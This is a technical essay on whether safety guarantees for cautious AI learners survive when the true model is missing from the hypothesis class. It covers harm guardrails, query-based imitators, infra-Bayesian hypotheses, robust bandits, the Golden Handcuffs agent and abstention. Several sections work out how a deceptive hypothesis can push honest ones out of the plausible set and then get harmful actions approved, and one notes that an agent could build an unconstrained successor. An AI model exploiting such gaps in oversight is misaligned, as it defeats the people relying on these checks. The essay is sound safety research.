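Ties between false theories cause a further problem. Suppose that, in the earlier fair-coin example, the first false theory also gives some action a 50 per cent chance of harm and the second gives it a 0.01 per cent chance. After 10,000 tosses, the second theory is more than 5,000 times as probable as the first in about 47 per cent of runs, and the guardrail's estimate of harm is then 0.01 per cent. Taking the maximum over a plausible set with α at $10^{-6}$ hardly helps, because the set excludes the first theory in about 45 per cent of runs.

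### What kind of closeness would be enough

An average gap permits a large error in a rare context, so a useful condition has to hold in every context. The simplest is a limit on the ratio of true harm to predicted harm. Suppose that in each context some plausible theory $\tau$ satisfies $h(\tau^*) \leq c\,h(\tau)$ for a fixed number $c$. Then

$$h(\tau^*) \leq c \max_{\tau \text{ plausible}} h(\tau)$$

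A designer who will accept a 1 per cent risk can set the veto threshold at 1 per cent divided by $c$. If $c$ is 2, the threshold is 0.5 per cent. If $c$ is 5,000, it is two in a million, which would probably block almost everything.

This condition is much weaker than realizability. It allows any error that makes a theory too pessimistic, and different theories can satisfy it in different contexts. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) makes a similar point about controllers that learn how a system behaves while keeping it within safety limits. The true dynamics may lie outside the controller's set of models, as long as the worst case in the set is at least as bad as reality for every state and action the controller considers.

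Another option is to limit the KL divergence in every context instead of its average. If the closest theory's harm prediction is never more than 0.001 nats from the truth, the two probabilities differ by at most 2.2 percentage points. The limit is tighter when the estimate is low:

| Theory's estimate of harm | Highest true probability with a gap of 0.001 nats |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
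| 0.01 per cent | 0.08 per cent |
| One in a billion | About one in 10,000 |

The last row still allows a 100,000-fold error. The remaining risk is small for a single action, but a system that took a million such actions could cause about a hundred accidents.

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses a comparable condition for a classifier, requiring some model in the class to be within κ of the true probability in every context. The guarantee applies only if κ is no larger than the error the designer will accept, because κ adds directly to the error. In the harm example, κ is about 0.5, although the average gap is a few millionths of a nat.

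Any condition that covers every context may be hard to establish. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that checking for realizability means checking that the system has an adequate model of the world, which is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. The objection also applies to the ratio condition, but less strongly, because a designer can add pessimistic theories without knowing the truth. A theory on which every action is certain to cause harm satisfies the condition, but it is useless because it blocks every action as long as it remains plausible.

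A more useful pessimistic theory could assign one type of action a 10 per cent chance of harm and otherwise match the leading theory. If it starts with a millionth of the leading theory's weight and α is $10^{-10}$, about 88 harmless trials are enough to remove it. Until then, the guardrail vetoes the action, so people have to run those trials. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help.

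### A safety bound relative to the posterior

A newer proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), avoids part of the problem by measuring safety against the Bayesian posterior instead of the truth. It describes a system that learns to assign probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Its training data separate direct observations from records of what people have claimed. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, and a guardrail blocks answers that the system predicts would raise the risk of harm too much.

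A theorem by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause too much harm even with the guardrail in place. The limit is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training makes some predictors more likely than others. The second is the largest factor by which training can increase this share. If the first were one in a trillion and the second 1,000, the limit would be one in a billion. They argue that both numbers are small because a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated errors, or very large ones, and training does not reward such errors.

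The paper assumes that the class contains a correct causal model, on the grounds that language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. But the safety theorem does not use this assumption, so it still holds when the truth is missing.

The theorem covers only harm as the posterior predicts it. If the posterior gives a dangerous action a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm, a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will allow the action and still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this. They exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, and treat whether the posterior can identify the relevant hazards as a separate question.

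They also expect a broad prior to give little weight to mechanisms that could carry out a difficult harmful plan. But if a deceptive hypothesis predicts better than the honest ones, its weight will grow relative to theirs as data accumulate, even if it starts small.

### When deceptive hypotheses predict better

Delaying the deception can't raise a deceptive hypothesis's posterior probability relative to the truth's. But if the truth is missing, a deceptive hypothesis that predicts more accurately than the honest ones becomes more probable relative to them as observations accumulate.

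Let $A$ be the ratio of the honest hypothesis's prior weight to the deceptive one's, and let $\Delta$ be the honest hypothesis's gap per step minus the deceptive one's. If $\Delta$ is positive, the honest hypothesis falls below the plausibility threshold after about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln A + \ln(1/\alpha)}{\Delta}$$

observations. Suppose the honest hypothesis starts with $2^{40}$ times as much weight, or about a trillion times. Its gap is 0.001 nats, the deceptive hypothesis has no gap until its chosen moment, and α is $10^{-6}$. The prior advantage is worth 27.7 nats and the threshold another 13.8, so the honest hypothesis drops out after about 41,500 observations. If its errors are small and evenly spread, chance typically moves this by about 9,000 either way. Lowering α to $10^{-12}$ extends the time by only a third, to about 55,000.

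After that, the maximum over plausible hypotheses can't include the honest hypothesis's high harm estimate, so the guardrail may approve the action the deceptive hypothesis chooses. An imitator may likewise act without asking, though it takes longer to reach this point because it learns only from queries. If the honest hypothesis gives heads a probability of 47.8 per cent and the deceptive one gives the true 50 per cent, their disagreement triggers a query at about 2 per cent of steps, so 41,500 queries take nearly two million steps.

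Hubinger described a similar danger in the discussion under michaelcohen's post. Deceptive models might all imitate the true one until they had pushed it out of the plausible set, then depart from it together. Cohen replied that this can't happen if α is low enough, because the inverse of the truth's posterior weight does not rise on average. That argument works only for the truth, since the inverse of an honest approximation's weight does tend to rise when it has a more accurate rival.

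The outcome then depends on whether a deceptive hypothesis would be more accurate. Cohen raised the puzzle that if some deceptive model can outweigh an honest model of real data, then a second deceptive model should be able to outweigh an honest model of data generated by the first, and so on. Christiano replied that the first deceptive model outweighs the honest one by replacing a poor simplicity prior with a better one, which lets it find the truth sooner, and that there is no reason for this to work a second time.

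A deceptive hypothesis gains only a limited number of nats from finding the truth sooner if the honest hypotheses eventually catch up, but when the truth is missing they may never do so. However, a deceptive hypothesis in the same class has the same limits on size and computing time, so it probably has a gap too. If the honest gap is 0.00100 nats per observation and the deceptive gap is 0.00099, the honest hypothesis lasts for about four million observations. If the honest hypothesis is more accurate by any steady amount, its lead grows. A small honest gap is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety here.

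Christiano's preferred approach is to target this difference by making the learner "epistemically competitive" with any attacker inside its hypotheses, so that it finds any improvement on its prior that the attacker finds. If this worked, $\Delta$ would be zero or negative and the deceptive hypothesis would have no steady advantage. It is still a goal, without a proven method for achieving it.

### How one mistake can remove an honest hypothesis

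Kosoy's algorithm deletes every hypothesis that an answer contradicts. The true hypothesis never makes a mistake, but an approximate one eventually will.

Suppose A, B and C are honest hypotheses with weights 0.46, 0.30 and 0.16, and D is a deceptive one with weight 0.08. The designer sets ε, the limit on deceptive weight, at 0.1, so the algorithm queries whenever the two sides differ by at most 0.1.

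| Query | Predict 0 | Predict 1 | Answer | Weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (0.46) | B, C and D (0.54) | 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | B (0.30) | C and D (0.24) | 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | C (0.16) | D (0.08) | 1 | 0.08 |

After three queries only D remains. The algorithm acts without asking whenever all remaining hypotheses agree, so from now on it does whatever D predicts. A, B and C might each have been right at thousands of other steps.

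The limit on the number of queries still holds, but it no longer indicates safety. A designer would see the queries stop early, just as they would if the algorithm were working.

One repair is to remove the agreement rule, so that the algorithm acts only when one side leads by more than ε. D's weight is below ε, so D can never decide an action alone. This repair is safe under Kosoy's other assumptions, including that a vote among honest hypotheses is safe even when they sometimes err. But once the remaining weight falls to ε or less, the algorithm queries at every later step. This could happen even if the class contains the truth. In the earlier example, the truth had weight $2^{-100}$ and the deceptive hypotheses $2^{-90}$, so the truth alone could never lead by more than ε.

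### Hypotheses that allow for their own errors

An honest hypothesis can avoid deletion at its first mistake by predicting with less than full certainty, but against a flawless deceptive rival this only delays deletion. Suppose it is wrong about one answer in 1,000 and gives its preferred answer a probability of 99.9 per cent. It loses 6.9 nats on each mistake and 0.001 on each correct answer, or about 0.008 nats per answer on average. With the same prior advantage of $2^{40}$ and the same threshold of $10^{-6}$, it survives for about 5,300 answers, compared with an average of 1,000 under full certainty.

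A theory of harm can also allow for error by giving every action at least, say, a 0.1 per cent probability of harm. The true probability is then at most 1,000 times the estimate. But to keep the true probability below 1 per cent using this ratio, the designer has to set the veto threshold at 0.001 per cent, which vetoes every action because no estimate is below 0.1 per cent. A fixed minimum therefore can't separate dangerous actions from safe ones. The theory has to allow for more error in unfamiliar contexts, so it has to detect them.

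A tempered posterior helps in a similar way. With an exponent of 0.1, the honest hypothesis in the main example lasts for about 415,000 observations instead of 41,500. Jewson also describes coarsened posteriors, which condition on the data being close to what the learner observed, not exactly equal to it. Such a posterior can be insensitive to small differences in accuracy, including the small advantage of a deceptive hypothesis. Both methods also keep ordinary false hypotheses plausible for longer, so the system asks for help or vetoes actions more often.

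### Coarser predictions

Combining outcomes into broader categories cannot increase the KL divergence. A model of a clerk's emails might have a gap of 23 nats per email, mostly because of her choice of words. It would lose the same prior advantage to a rival with no gap and fall below the threshold after two emails. If the learner predicts only whether she approves the request, the gap might be 0.001 nats, and the honest hypothesis would stay above the threshold for 41,500 decisions. A deceptive hypothesis also has less influence when it can only change a yes to a no.

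Bengio and colleagues list something similar among their open problems. They want bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly.

Coarser predictions do not fix the harm example, where the prediction was already yes or no and the average gap was tiny. They can also hide the danger. For example, "approve the request" covers both a routine refund and a payment that empties the company's account, so an error about the second has little effect on a model's overall accuracy.

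### Resets and shorter runs

A learner could also return to its prior weights at regular intervals. If it resets every 10,000 observations, the honest hypothesis in the main example loses only 10 nats of its 27.7-nat lead before each reset. It is still about 50 million times as probable as its rival by then, so the rival never becomes plausible. This works well if the honest hypothesis starts far ahead. If the deceptive hypotheses start ahead, a reset makes things worse because it brings back the ones that earlier queries had eliminated. The learner also has to repeat its early queries after each reset.

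Resetting an imitator's weights doesn't undo actions it may already have taken, such as sending money or deleting files. Errors can also build up even in a short run. A gap of 0.001 nats per step adds up to 0.1 nats over 100 steps, which is enough to allow the imitator to give a probability of up to 9.5 per cent to an event that the demonstrator would never cause. Over 10,000 steps, the limit is above 99.99 per cent.

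*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines how such errors grow with sequence length. Earlier work showed that next-token prediction with log loss can avoid amplifying errors when the model class is well specified. The paper shows that when the class is misspecified, a learner could still avoid the amplification in principle, but efficient algorithms can reduce it only up to a fundamental limit. Short runs are therefore useful, but they can't guarantee that disasters remain rare.

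### Which bounds survive

The table compares three cases by how far the closest hypothesis is from the truth. In the first, the gap is 0.001 nats on average. In the second, it is at most 0.001 nats in every context, and this limit also covers predictions of harm. In the third, the gap can be any size. Any guarantee in the last column also holds in the other two.

| Guarantee | What it needs | Small average gap | Small worst-case gap | No limit on the gap |
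|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total error of the mixture | Truth in the class | The constant plus 0.001 nats per step | The same | Total loss close to that of the best hypothesis |
| Safety of the imitator | True policy in the plausible set | No limit on rare bad actions | Own probability for an action at most 2.2 points too high at each step, while the closest policy stays plausible | No action gets more probability than any plausible policy gives it |
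| Limit on the imitator's queries | True policy in the class | None | None | None |
| Harm bound for independent observations | Truth in the class | Estimate eventually at least as high as the closest theory's | True harm eventually at most 2.2 points above the estimate | Estimate eventually at least as high as the closest theory's, if no other theory ties with it |
| Harm bound from the plausible set | Truth in the plausible set | Estimate at least as high as any plausible theory's | True harm at most 2.2 points above the estimate, while the closest theory stays plausible | Estimate at least as high as any plausible theory's |
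| Kosoy's elimination count | Truth with enough weight, few deceptive hypotheses, certain predictions | Limit on queries, but no safety once only deceptive hypotheses remain | Everything, because a prediction made with certainty can't be slightly wrong | Limit on queries only |
| Bound on dangerous predictors | Few dangerous predictors at any loss level, and training that doesn't favour them | Holds for harm as the posterior predicts it | Also limits true harm, once the posterior settles on the closest theory | Holds for harm as the posterior predicts it |

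## Guarantees that do not need the truth in the class

When the truth may be outside the learner's hypothesis class, learning theorists usually compare the learner with the best member of the class instead of with the truth. Guarantees of this kind are called agnostic. The Bayesian mixture already has one, since its total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most a constant. Other researchers keep an assumption about the truth but weaken it, for example by requiring only that a partial description of the world be right.

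### Competing with the best member

Suppose a learner has to choose a rule from a class $\Pi$ for labelling examples, and let $L(\pi)$ be the share of new examples that rule $\pi$ labels wrongly. An agnostic learner returns a rule $\hat\pi$ that, with high probability, satisfies

$$L(\hat\pi) \leq \inf_{\pi \in \Pi} L(\pi) + \varepsilon$$

whatever process generates the examples, as long as they are independent draws from one distribution. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, describes the theory of this problem as more or less complete. A learner can achieve the guarantee exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. Picking the rule with the fewest errors on the data is then close to the best method.

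An agnostic guarantee ensures that a learner does nearly as well as the best member of its class, but even the best member may be dangerous. Suppose a company's system can only approve every payment request or refuse every one, and one request in 100,000 is a fraud that would bankrupt the company. Approving everything is the right decision 99.999 per cent of the time, so a learner with a perfect agnostic guarantee approves everything and eventually bankrupts the company.

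A better hypothesis class would not prevent irreversible errors. For a learner that acts, theorists measure regret, which is the total reward it misses by not following the best policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the learner loses about 1,000 units over a million steps. The average loss is 0.001 per step, but any one mistake could be a bankruptcy. Giving bankruptcy a larger penalty doesn't help much, because regret bounds grow with the range of possible rewards. If the penalty is a million units, a bound proportional to the range rises to a billion, which still allows 1,000 bankruptcies.

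Some theorems also measure regret from the learner's current state onward. Once the company is bankrupt, every policy earns nothing, so the learner's regret from then on is zero.

### The cost when actions have consequences

Agnostic guarantees are also much more expensive in reinforcement learning, where a learner's actions affect what it sees next. Li considers episodes of $H$ steps with $A$ possible actions at each step. For some policy classes $\Pi$, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one takes a number of samples of at least the order of

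$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\ |\Pi|,\ |\mathcal{X}|A\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of states. With two actions and 50 steps, $A^H$ is about $10^{15}$, so the learner needs a small class or a small world to do much better.

Many classes are easier than this, and Li measures how much easier with a quantity called the spanning capacity. It is the largest number of state–action pairs that policies in the class can reach at any single step of any environment without randomness. This number matters because the reward could be at just one of those pairs, and each episode checks only one of them. The spanning capacity for 50 steps is only 51 if every policy in the class takes action 0 everywhere except in one state, but it is $2^{50}$ if the class contains every policy and the world has enough states.

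One of Li's results is relevant to learners that ask a person for help. The learner can ask an expert how much reward each action would lead to if the expert took over afterwards. If the expert's policy is in the class, the number of samples the learner needs grows only polynomially with the number of actions, the number of steps and the logarithm of the size of the class. If it isn't, the learner may need a number of samples at least proportional to the spanning capacity. Expert advice can therefore lose most of its advantage when realizability fails. This is a worst-case result about finding the best policy in the class, and a learner that only had to avoid disaster might need fewer samples. On the other hand, Li's environments restart after every episode, so even these sample requirements are for a setting where no mistake is permanent.

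### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption rather than removing it. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents the theory as a way to handle misspecified priors, built on the older theory of imprecise probability. Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, gave an example on the podcast AXRP (2021). The world is an infinite sequence of bits, and a hypothesis fixes the even-numbered bits at zero but leaves the odd-numbered bits unconstrained.

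An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give every bit a probability, so it can't predict the even bits while making no claim about the odd ones. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can, because it is a set of probability distributions. Here the set contains every distribution in which the even bits are certain to be zero. The odd bits can follow any pattern, including one that no computer could produce. The set is called a credal set because it is closed and convex, and convexity means that it contains every weighted average of its members.

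The interviewer asked why the learner shouldn't just average over the set. Kosoy replied that the average is itself a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits, which the learner knows nothing about. In a later interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she added that averaging has technical problems when the space is infinite-dimensional.

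The difference shows up when the learner has to act. Suppose it can bet on each bit before seeing it. A correct bet wins 90 cents, a wrong one loses $1, and passing costs nothing. An infra-Bayesian learner values each action $a$ by its worst expected reward over the set $K$, and picks the action with the highest value:

$$v_K(a) = \min_{P \in K} \mathbf{E}_P[r(a)]$$

Here $r(a)$ is the reward from action $a$.

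| Action | Worst case at an even bit | Worst case at an odd bit |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on 0 | +$0.90 | −$1.00 |
| Bet on 1 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Bet on a coin toss | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |
| Pass | $0 | $0 |

The learner bets on 0 at even bits and passes at odd ones. A Bayesian whose averaged prediction gives the next odd bit a 70 per cent chance of being 1 expects to gain 33 cents by betting on 1. If whoever chooses the odd bits can predict his bets and chooses against them, he loses $1 on every such bet.

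The table assumes that nobody can predict the coin toss. At the better odds that Omega offered Bob, the worst-case rule would recommend tossing a coin, which Bob had no reason to do.

### Updating a set of distributions

Learning from data is harder with a set of distributions than with a single one. Kosoy points out that the obvious method, updating every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, can make a learner abandon its own plans.

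For example, someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin of completely unknown bias, then tells the learner only whether they match. The learner can bet that the fair coin landed heads, winning $1.10 or losing $1. Before the announcement, the chance of heads is 1/2 under every distribution in the set, so the bet is worth five cents on average even in the worst case. If the coins match, the fair coin is heads exactly when the second one is, so the chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and the worst case is now a loss of $1. The same is true if they differ. The learner therefore refuses the bet after either announcement, although taking it regardless of the announcement would have earned five cents on average.

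One solution is to choose a complete policy in advance and follow it. Kosoy and Appel also introduced objects that are more general than credal sets and have a consistent update rule.

### Some partial description still has to be true

A learner can give prior weights to several partial hypotheses, just as a Bayesian does with complete ones. Kosoy says the learner will learn and exploit a hypothesis if its set contains the real world. This still requires a weaker form of realizability, in which the learner needs a true description of something useful but not a true model of everything. The set of all distributions always contains the truth, but it is useless because every bet in the example then loses money in the worst case, so the learner always passes.

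A partial hypothesis can also be false. The hypothesis above is refuted if any even bit is 1. The designer could allow for errors by requiring only that each even bit is 0 with probability at least 99 per cent, given everything before it. Betting on 0 at even bits then has a worst case of 88 cents.

This covers a world in which each even bit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being 1. It doesn't cover a world in which every thousandth even bit is certain to be 1, even though errors are equally common there, because the condition fails completely at those steps. A guardrail's estimate of harm presents the same difficulty, since a small average error could hide a large error in a rare context. But with a partial hypothesis, the designer can leave predictions in that context unspecified, though the learner will then be cautious there.

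### Robust bandits

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies whether a computer could learn with such hypotheses in a reasonable time. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms, and receives a reward. Its choice does not affect what the arms can do in later rounds.

In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns every arm a credal set of possible outcome distributions. An adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis $h^*$ at the start. In each round the learner chooses an arm $x$, the adversary chooses any distribution in $h^*(x)$, and the learner sees an outcome $y$ drawn from it. The learner knows the reward $r(x,y)$ for every arm and outcome. The best reward per round that the true hypothesis can guarantee is

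$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbf{E}_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)]$$

and regret over $T$ rounds is $T V^*$ minus the learner's total expected reward.

Suppose the outcome is a point $(y_1, y_2)$ in a disc of radius 1, the arm $x$ is a number between −1 and 1, and the reward is $y_1 + y_2/2$. The true hypothesis fixes the mean of $y_1$ at $x/2$ and leaves $y_2$ open, like the odd bits. The best arm is $x = 1$, which raises the mean of $y_1$ to its maximum of 0.5. The mean of $y_2$ must then be at least −0.866 to stay in the disc, so $V^* \approx 0.5 - 0.866/2 \approx 0.067$. The learner has low regret if it earns about 0.067 per round, even if someone who knew the adversary's choices could have earned far more. This standard is weaker than competing with the best policy in hindsight, which is the main reason the problem is easier.

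Kosoy and Pathak prove that a learner can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, in time polynomial in $T$ and the problem size. No learner can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

The method is introduced with a simpler learner, whose regret grows like $T^{2/3}$. This learner keeps a region of combinations of arms and mean outcomes that it considers possible, which starts very small. It picks the arm with the best worst case within the region, plays it for a block of rounds, and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. If the average falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can't be many. The learner may never discover some of the adversary's options, but only ones the adversary never used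 against it.

The polynomial-time result covers only a narrow class of problems. The arms and outcomes must each form a ball, the reward must be linear, and each hypothesis must consist of linear equations relating the arm to the mean outcome. The solutions of those equations must also pass through the interior of the outcome ball. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time learner exists for them unless a widely believed conjecture is false. They call the work a small step towards methods for alignment.

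The learner's way of exploring is a larger limitation for safety. Its region starts too small, so it underestimates what the adversary can do, tries arms that may turn out badly, and learns from the results. This is efficient when every round starts afresh, but dangerous if one bad choice could end the run.

### An agent that expects to lose a great deal

Ebtekar and Cohen designed their agent to avoid such trials. It maximises expected reward under a Bayesian mixture of possible environments. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent assigns some probability to rewards as low as $-L$, for some large $L$. After a long period of good rewards, trying anything new could, under its beliefs, gain it little and lose it a great deal, so they call the design Golden Handcuffs.

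The agent computes the value of its best plan as a weighted average of future rewards, with less weight on later ones. If the value is −1 or below, a trusted mentor chooses the next action. If the agent assigns probability $q$ to a reward of $-L$ forever, the value is at most $1 - (L+1)q$. When $L$ is 1,000, a 0.2 per cent chance of permanent disaster is therefore enough for the mentor to choose.

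Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn strategies it would not have tried. In the schedule that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, whenever the agent is in control at step $t$, a mentor takes over with probability $t^{-1/3}$, for a period that grows with the logarithm of $t$. If each future reward counts for 90 per cent of the one before, random takeovers alone give mentors about 19 per cent of the decisions around step one million and about 0.5 per cent around step one trillion.

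The capability theorem shows that the number of steps, among the first $T$, at which following some mentor would be noticeably better than following the agent grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. The proof assumes that the true environment $\mu$ is in the mixture with weight $w_\mu$, and the bound includes $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. Its constants are large. With $L$ at 1,000, a weight of $2^{-100}$ and a single mentor, the explicit bound is uninformative until after $10^{25}$ steps.

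The same weight appears in the limit on how often the agent defers for safety. If $\gamma$ is the factor by which each future reward is discounted, the expected number of such steps is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

With the same numbers and $\gamma$ at 0.9, this is about 690,000.

### A safety proof that does not use the true environment

The safety theorem concerns simple events, meaning those that a short program can recognise in the history of the agent's actions, observations and rewards. If $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises event $E$, and

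$$L \geq 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a fixed constant $C$, then the optimising policy never takes an action that completes $E$ until a mentor has done so.

The agent's prior covers every environment that a program can generate, in a broad sense, and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any program that fits the history so far, the prior also contains a variant that makes the same predictions until $E$ occurs, then predicts a reward of $-L$ forever. The variant needs extra bits only to recognise $E$ and switch, so its weight is at least a fixed fraction of the original's. Data seen before $E$ occurs can't change this ratio. Across all programs, the agent therefore gives at least that fraction of its belief to permanent disaster when $E$ first occurs. If $L$ is large enough, any action that completes $E$ has a value of −1 or below. The optimising policy acts only when its best action has a value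 above −1, so it never picks an action that completes $E$.

This proof does not require the true environment to be in the mixture, although Ebtekar and Cohen assume that it is when they define the agent. The proof compares each variant with the program it copies, and neither has to match the true environment. Cohen and Hutter's earlier proof did need the true model, and its bound, unlike the new one, got worse as the true environment became more complex.

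This matters even for a prior that covers every computable environment. No program can compute the agent's own choices, so an overseer who reacts to the agent's current value estimate may fall outside the class. The limits on regret and deferrals then no longer apply, and the agent might defer to its mentors far more often. But its optimising policy still can't be the first to complete a simple event.

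The argument also works for a small class in which every hypothesis is false, although Ebtekar and Cohen do not discuss this case. For each event on a list, the designer adds a disaster variant of every hypothesis. Let $c$ be the weight of the variant for one event relative to its original, and $s$ the sum of these ratios over the list. As long as some original hypothesis gives the history a positive probability, the agent's belief in permanent disaster when the event first occurs is at least $c/(1+s)$. With 1,000 events and each $c$ at one in a million, an $L$ of about two million is enough. The protective copies that a designer could give the imitator are similar, but they needed one of the leading hypotheses to keep a large share of the posterior weight. Here all the hypotheses contribute to the bound, so it doesn't matter which has the most posterior weight.

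### What the handcuffs do not prevent

The theorem covers events that the agent's own action completes, such as sending a payment to itself. It doesn't rule out an action whose harmful result appears only in the next observation, such as a bank balance falling to zero. The agent then hands over to a mentor only after the balance has fallen. To avoid the action, the agent has to predict its result, which a misspecified mixture may fail to do. Realizability therefore still matters for harms that the designer can't describe in terms of the action itself.

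The required $L$ grows exponentially with the length of the description. If recognising an event takes 50 bits, including the constant $C$, $L$ must be about $10^{15}$. With the same discounting and prior weight as before, this raises the limit on safety deferrals to about $8 \times 10^{17}$ steps.

Protection weakens as a mentor repeats an event. The optimising policy can complete $E$ for the $n$th time only if $n \log_2^2(n+1)$ exceeds $L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$. If $L$ is a million times the minimum, only mentors can complete $E$ for roughly the first 6,000 times.

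Ebtekar and Cohen list other limitations. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may be unable to achieve anything its mentors could not. The mentors must be safe even when they take over a situation someone else created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

### Abstaining far from familiar inputs

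*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* relies on a mentor, who may not always be available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) let the agent do nothing instead of asking for help. At each step, the agent sees an input, represented as a point in $n$-dimensional space, and either abstains for a reward of 0 or commits to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

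The main assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which means that rewards change gradually. If two inputs are a distance $d$ apart, the expected rewards from committing differ by at most $\lambda d$, for a known number $\lambda$. Committing also earns a positive reward at the origin, which represents the most familiar input. The agent needs no list of hypotheses, but the true reward function must be Lipschitz continuous.

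Liaw and Plaut first show why caution is necessary. Suppose the reward from committing is 1 minus $\lambda$ times the distance from the origin, and the chance that an input is more than $d$ away is $1/d$ for every $d$ above 1. The average distance is infinite, so an agent that always commits on the first step, as many standard bandit algorithms do, has infinite expected regret from that step alone.

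In some cases, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret tends to zero, however cautious it is. Suppose the run lasts $T$ steps and every input is at distance $T$. Committing might earn 1 every time, or it might lose about $\lambda T$. A single trial would show which is true, but it could lose as much as the whole run could earn. An agent that never commits may miss a reward of 1 at every step.

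Their algorithm commits only inside a ball around the origin with radius $\ln T$. It divides the ball into small cubes and keeps committing in each one until the data show that committing there is harmful. Outside the ball it always abstains. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, regret is at most of order

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,p$$

where $p$ is the probability that an input falls outside the ball. Both terms grow more slowly than $T$.

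The agent makes harmful choices inside the ball, but rewards change gradually, which limits the loss from each choice. In a run of a million steps, the radius is about 14, so no single choice loses much more than $14\lambda$ on average. The radius grows to about 28 for a trillion steps, so the agent accepts larger losses when it has longer to make up for them. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any error in their model counts as reparable if the run is long enough.

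The bound is useful only when the input dimension $n$ is small. Ignoring constant factors and inputs outside the ball, it takes about 25 million steps for the bound to improve on always abstaining when $n$ is 1, and about $10^{390}$ steps when $n$ is 10.

Gradual change is also a strong assumption for many decisions an AI system might make. Two payment requests can differ by one digit in the account number, yet one pays a supplier and the other a thief. The designer would have to choose a measure of distance that puts them far apart, which requires knowing what makes a request dangerous. Abstaining must also be safe, but a car in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre can't safely abstain.

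### What replaces realizability

The table compares the assumptions behind each guarantee.

| Guarantee | What it needs instead of a true hypothesis | What it promises | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic learning | Enough data for the size of the class | Performance close to the best policy in the class | The best policy is dangerous, or the learner makes a fatal mistake while finding it |
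| Robust bandits | A true partial description made of linear equations | Average reward close to what that description guarantees | The learner has to try bad arms to find out about them |
| Golden Handcuffs, safety theorem | A disaster variant of every hypothesis, and safe mentors | The optimising policy is never the first to complete a simple event | The harm is hard to describe, or appears only after the action |
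| Liaw and Plaut's abstention | Rewards that change gradually at a known rate, independent inputs, and a safe way to do nothing | Average regret that tends to zero | Limited losses near familiar inputs |

The Golden Handcuffs condition on hypotheses is the easiest to guarantee because it concerns the prior, which the designer writes. Whether rewards change gradually, or whether a partial description is true, depends on the world. The designer still has to know which events to guard against and find mentors who will not cause them. For a payment system, "send money to an account that no person has approved" might be simple enough to list as one of these events, but "do something that the company will regret" would not be.

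## Experiments that could test the question

The travel agency and the gambling machine, the two simulations closest to the safety theorems, both included the truth in the hypothesis class. Tests of language models are closer to real systems, but nobody can list a language model's hypotheses. A decisive experiment would exclude the truth from the hypothesis class, so that the closest remaining hypothesis differs from it by a known amount, and measure what a cautious learner then does.

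### How tight the harm bound was

In their gambling-machine simulation, Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the guardrail's estimate of harm was at least as high as the true probability. An agent pulled levers at random for 10,000 episodes while the guardrail estimated harm but blocked nothing. The estimate was often high enough even when α was above about 0.001, where the theorem no longer guarantees anything in this setting.

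That success rate came mostly from safe actions. When the true chance of harm was 50 per cent, a guardrail with a large α usually gave an estimate below that. A good overall record can therefore hide failures on the most dangerous actions, even when the hypothesis class contains the truth.

Another guardrail used the true probabilities of harm. It prevented nearly all explosions when its veto threshold was strict, but it allowed many at a threshold of 10 per cent, because taking 25 actions with a 10 per cent risk each gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion. A better hypothesis class therefore can't make up for a threshold that is too loose for the length of the run.

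### Whether language models update like Bayesians

A language model can learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether this learning has a property that Bayesian learning must have when the order of the observations doesn't matter:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

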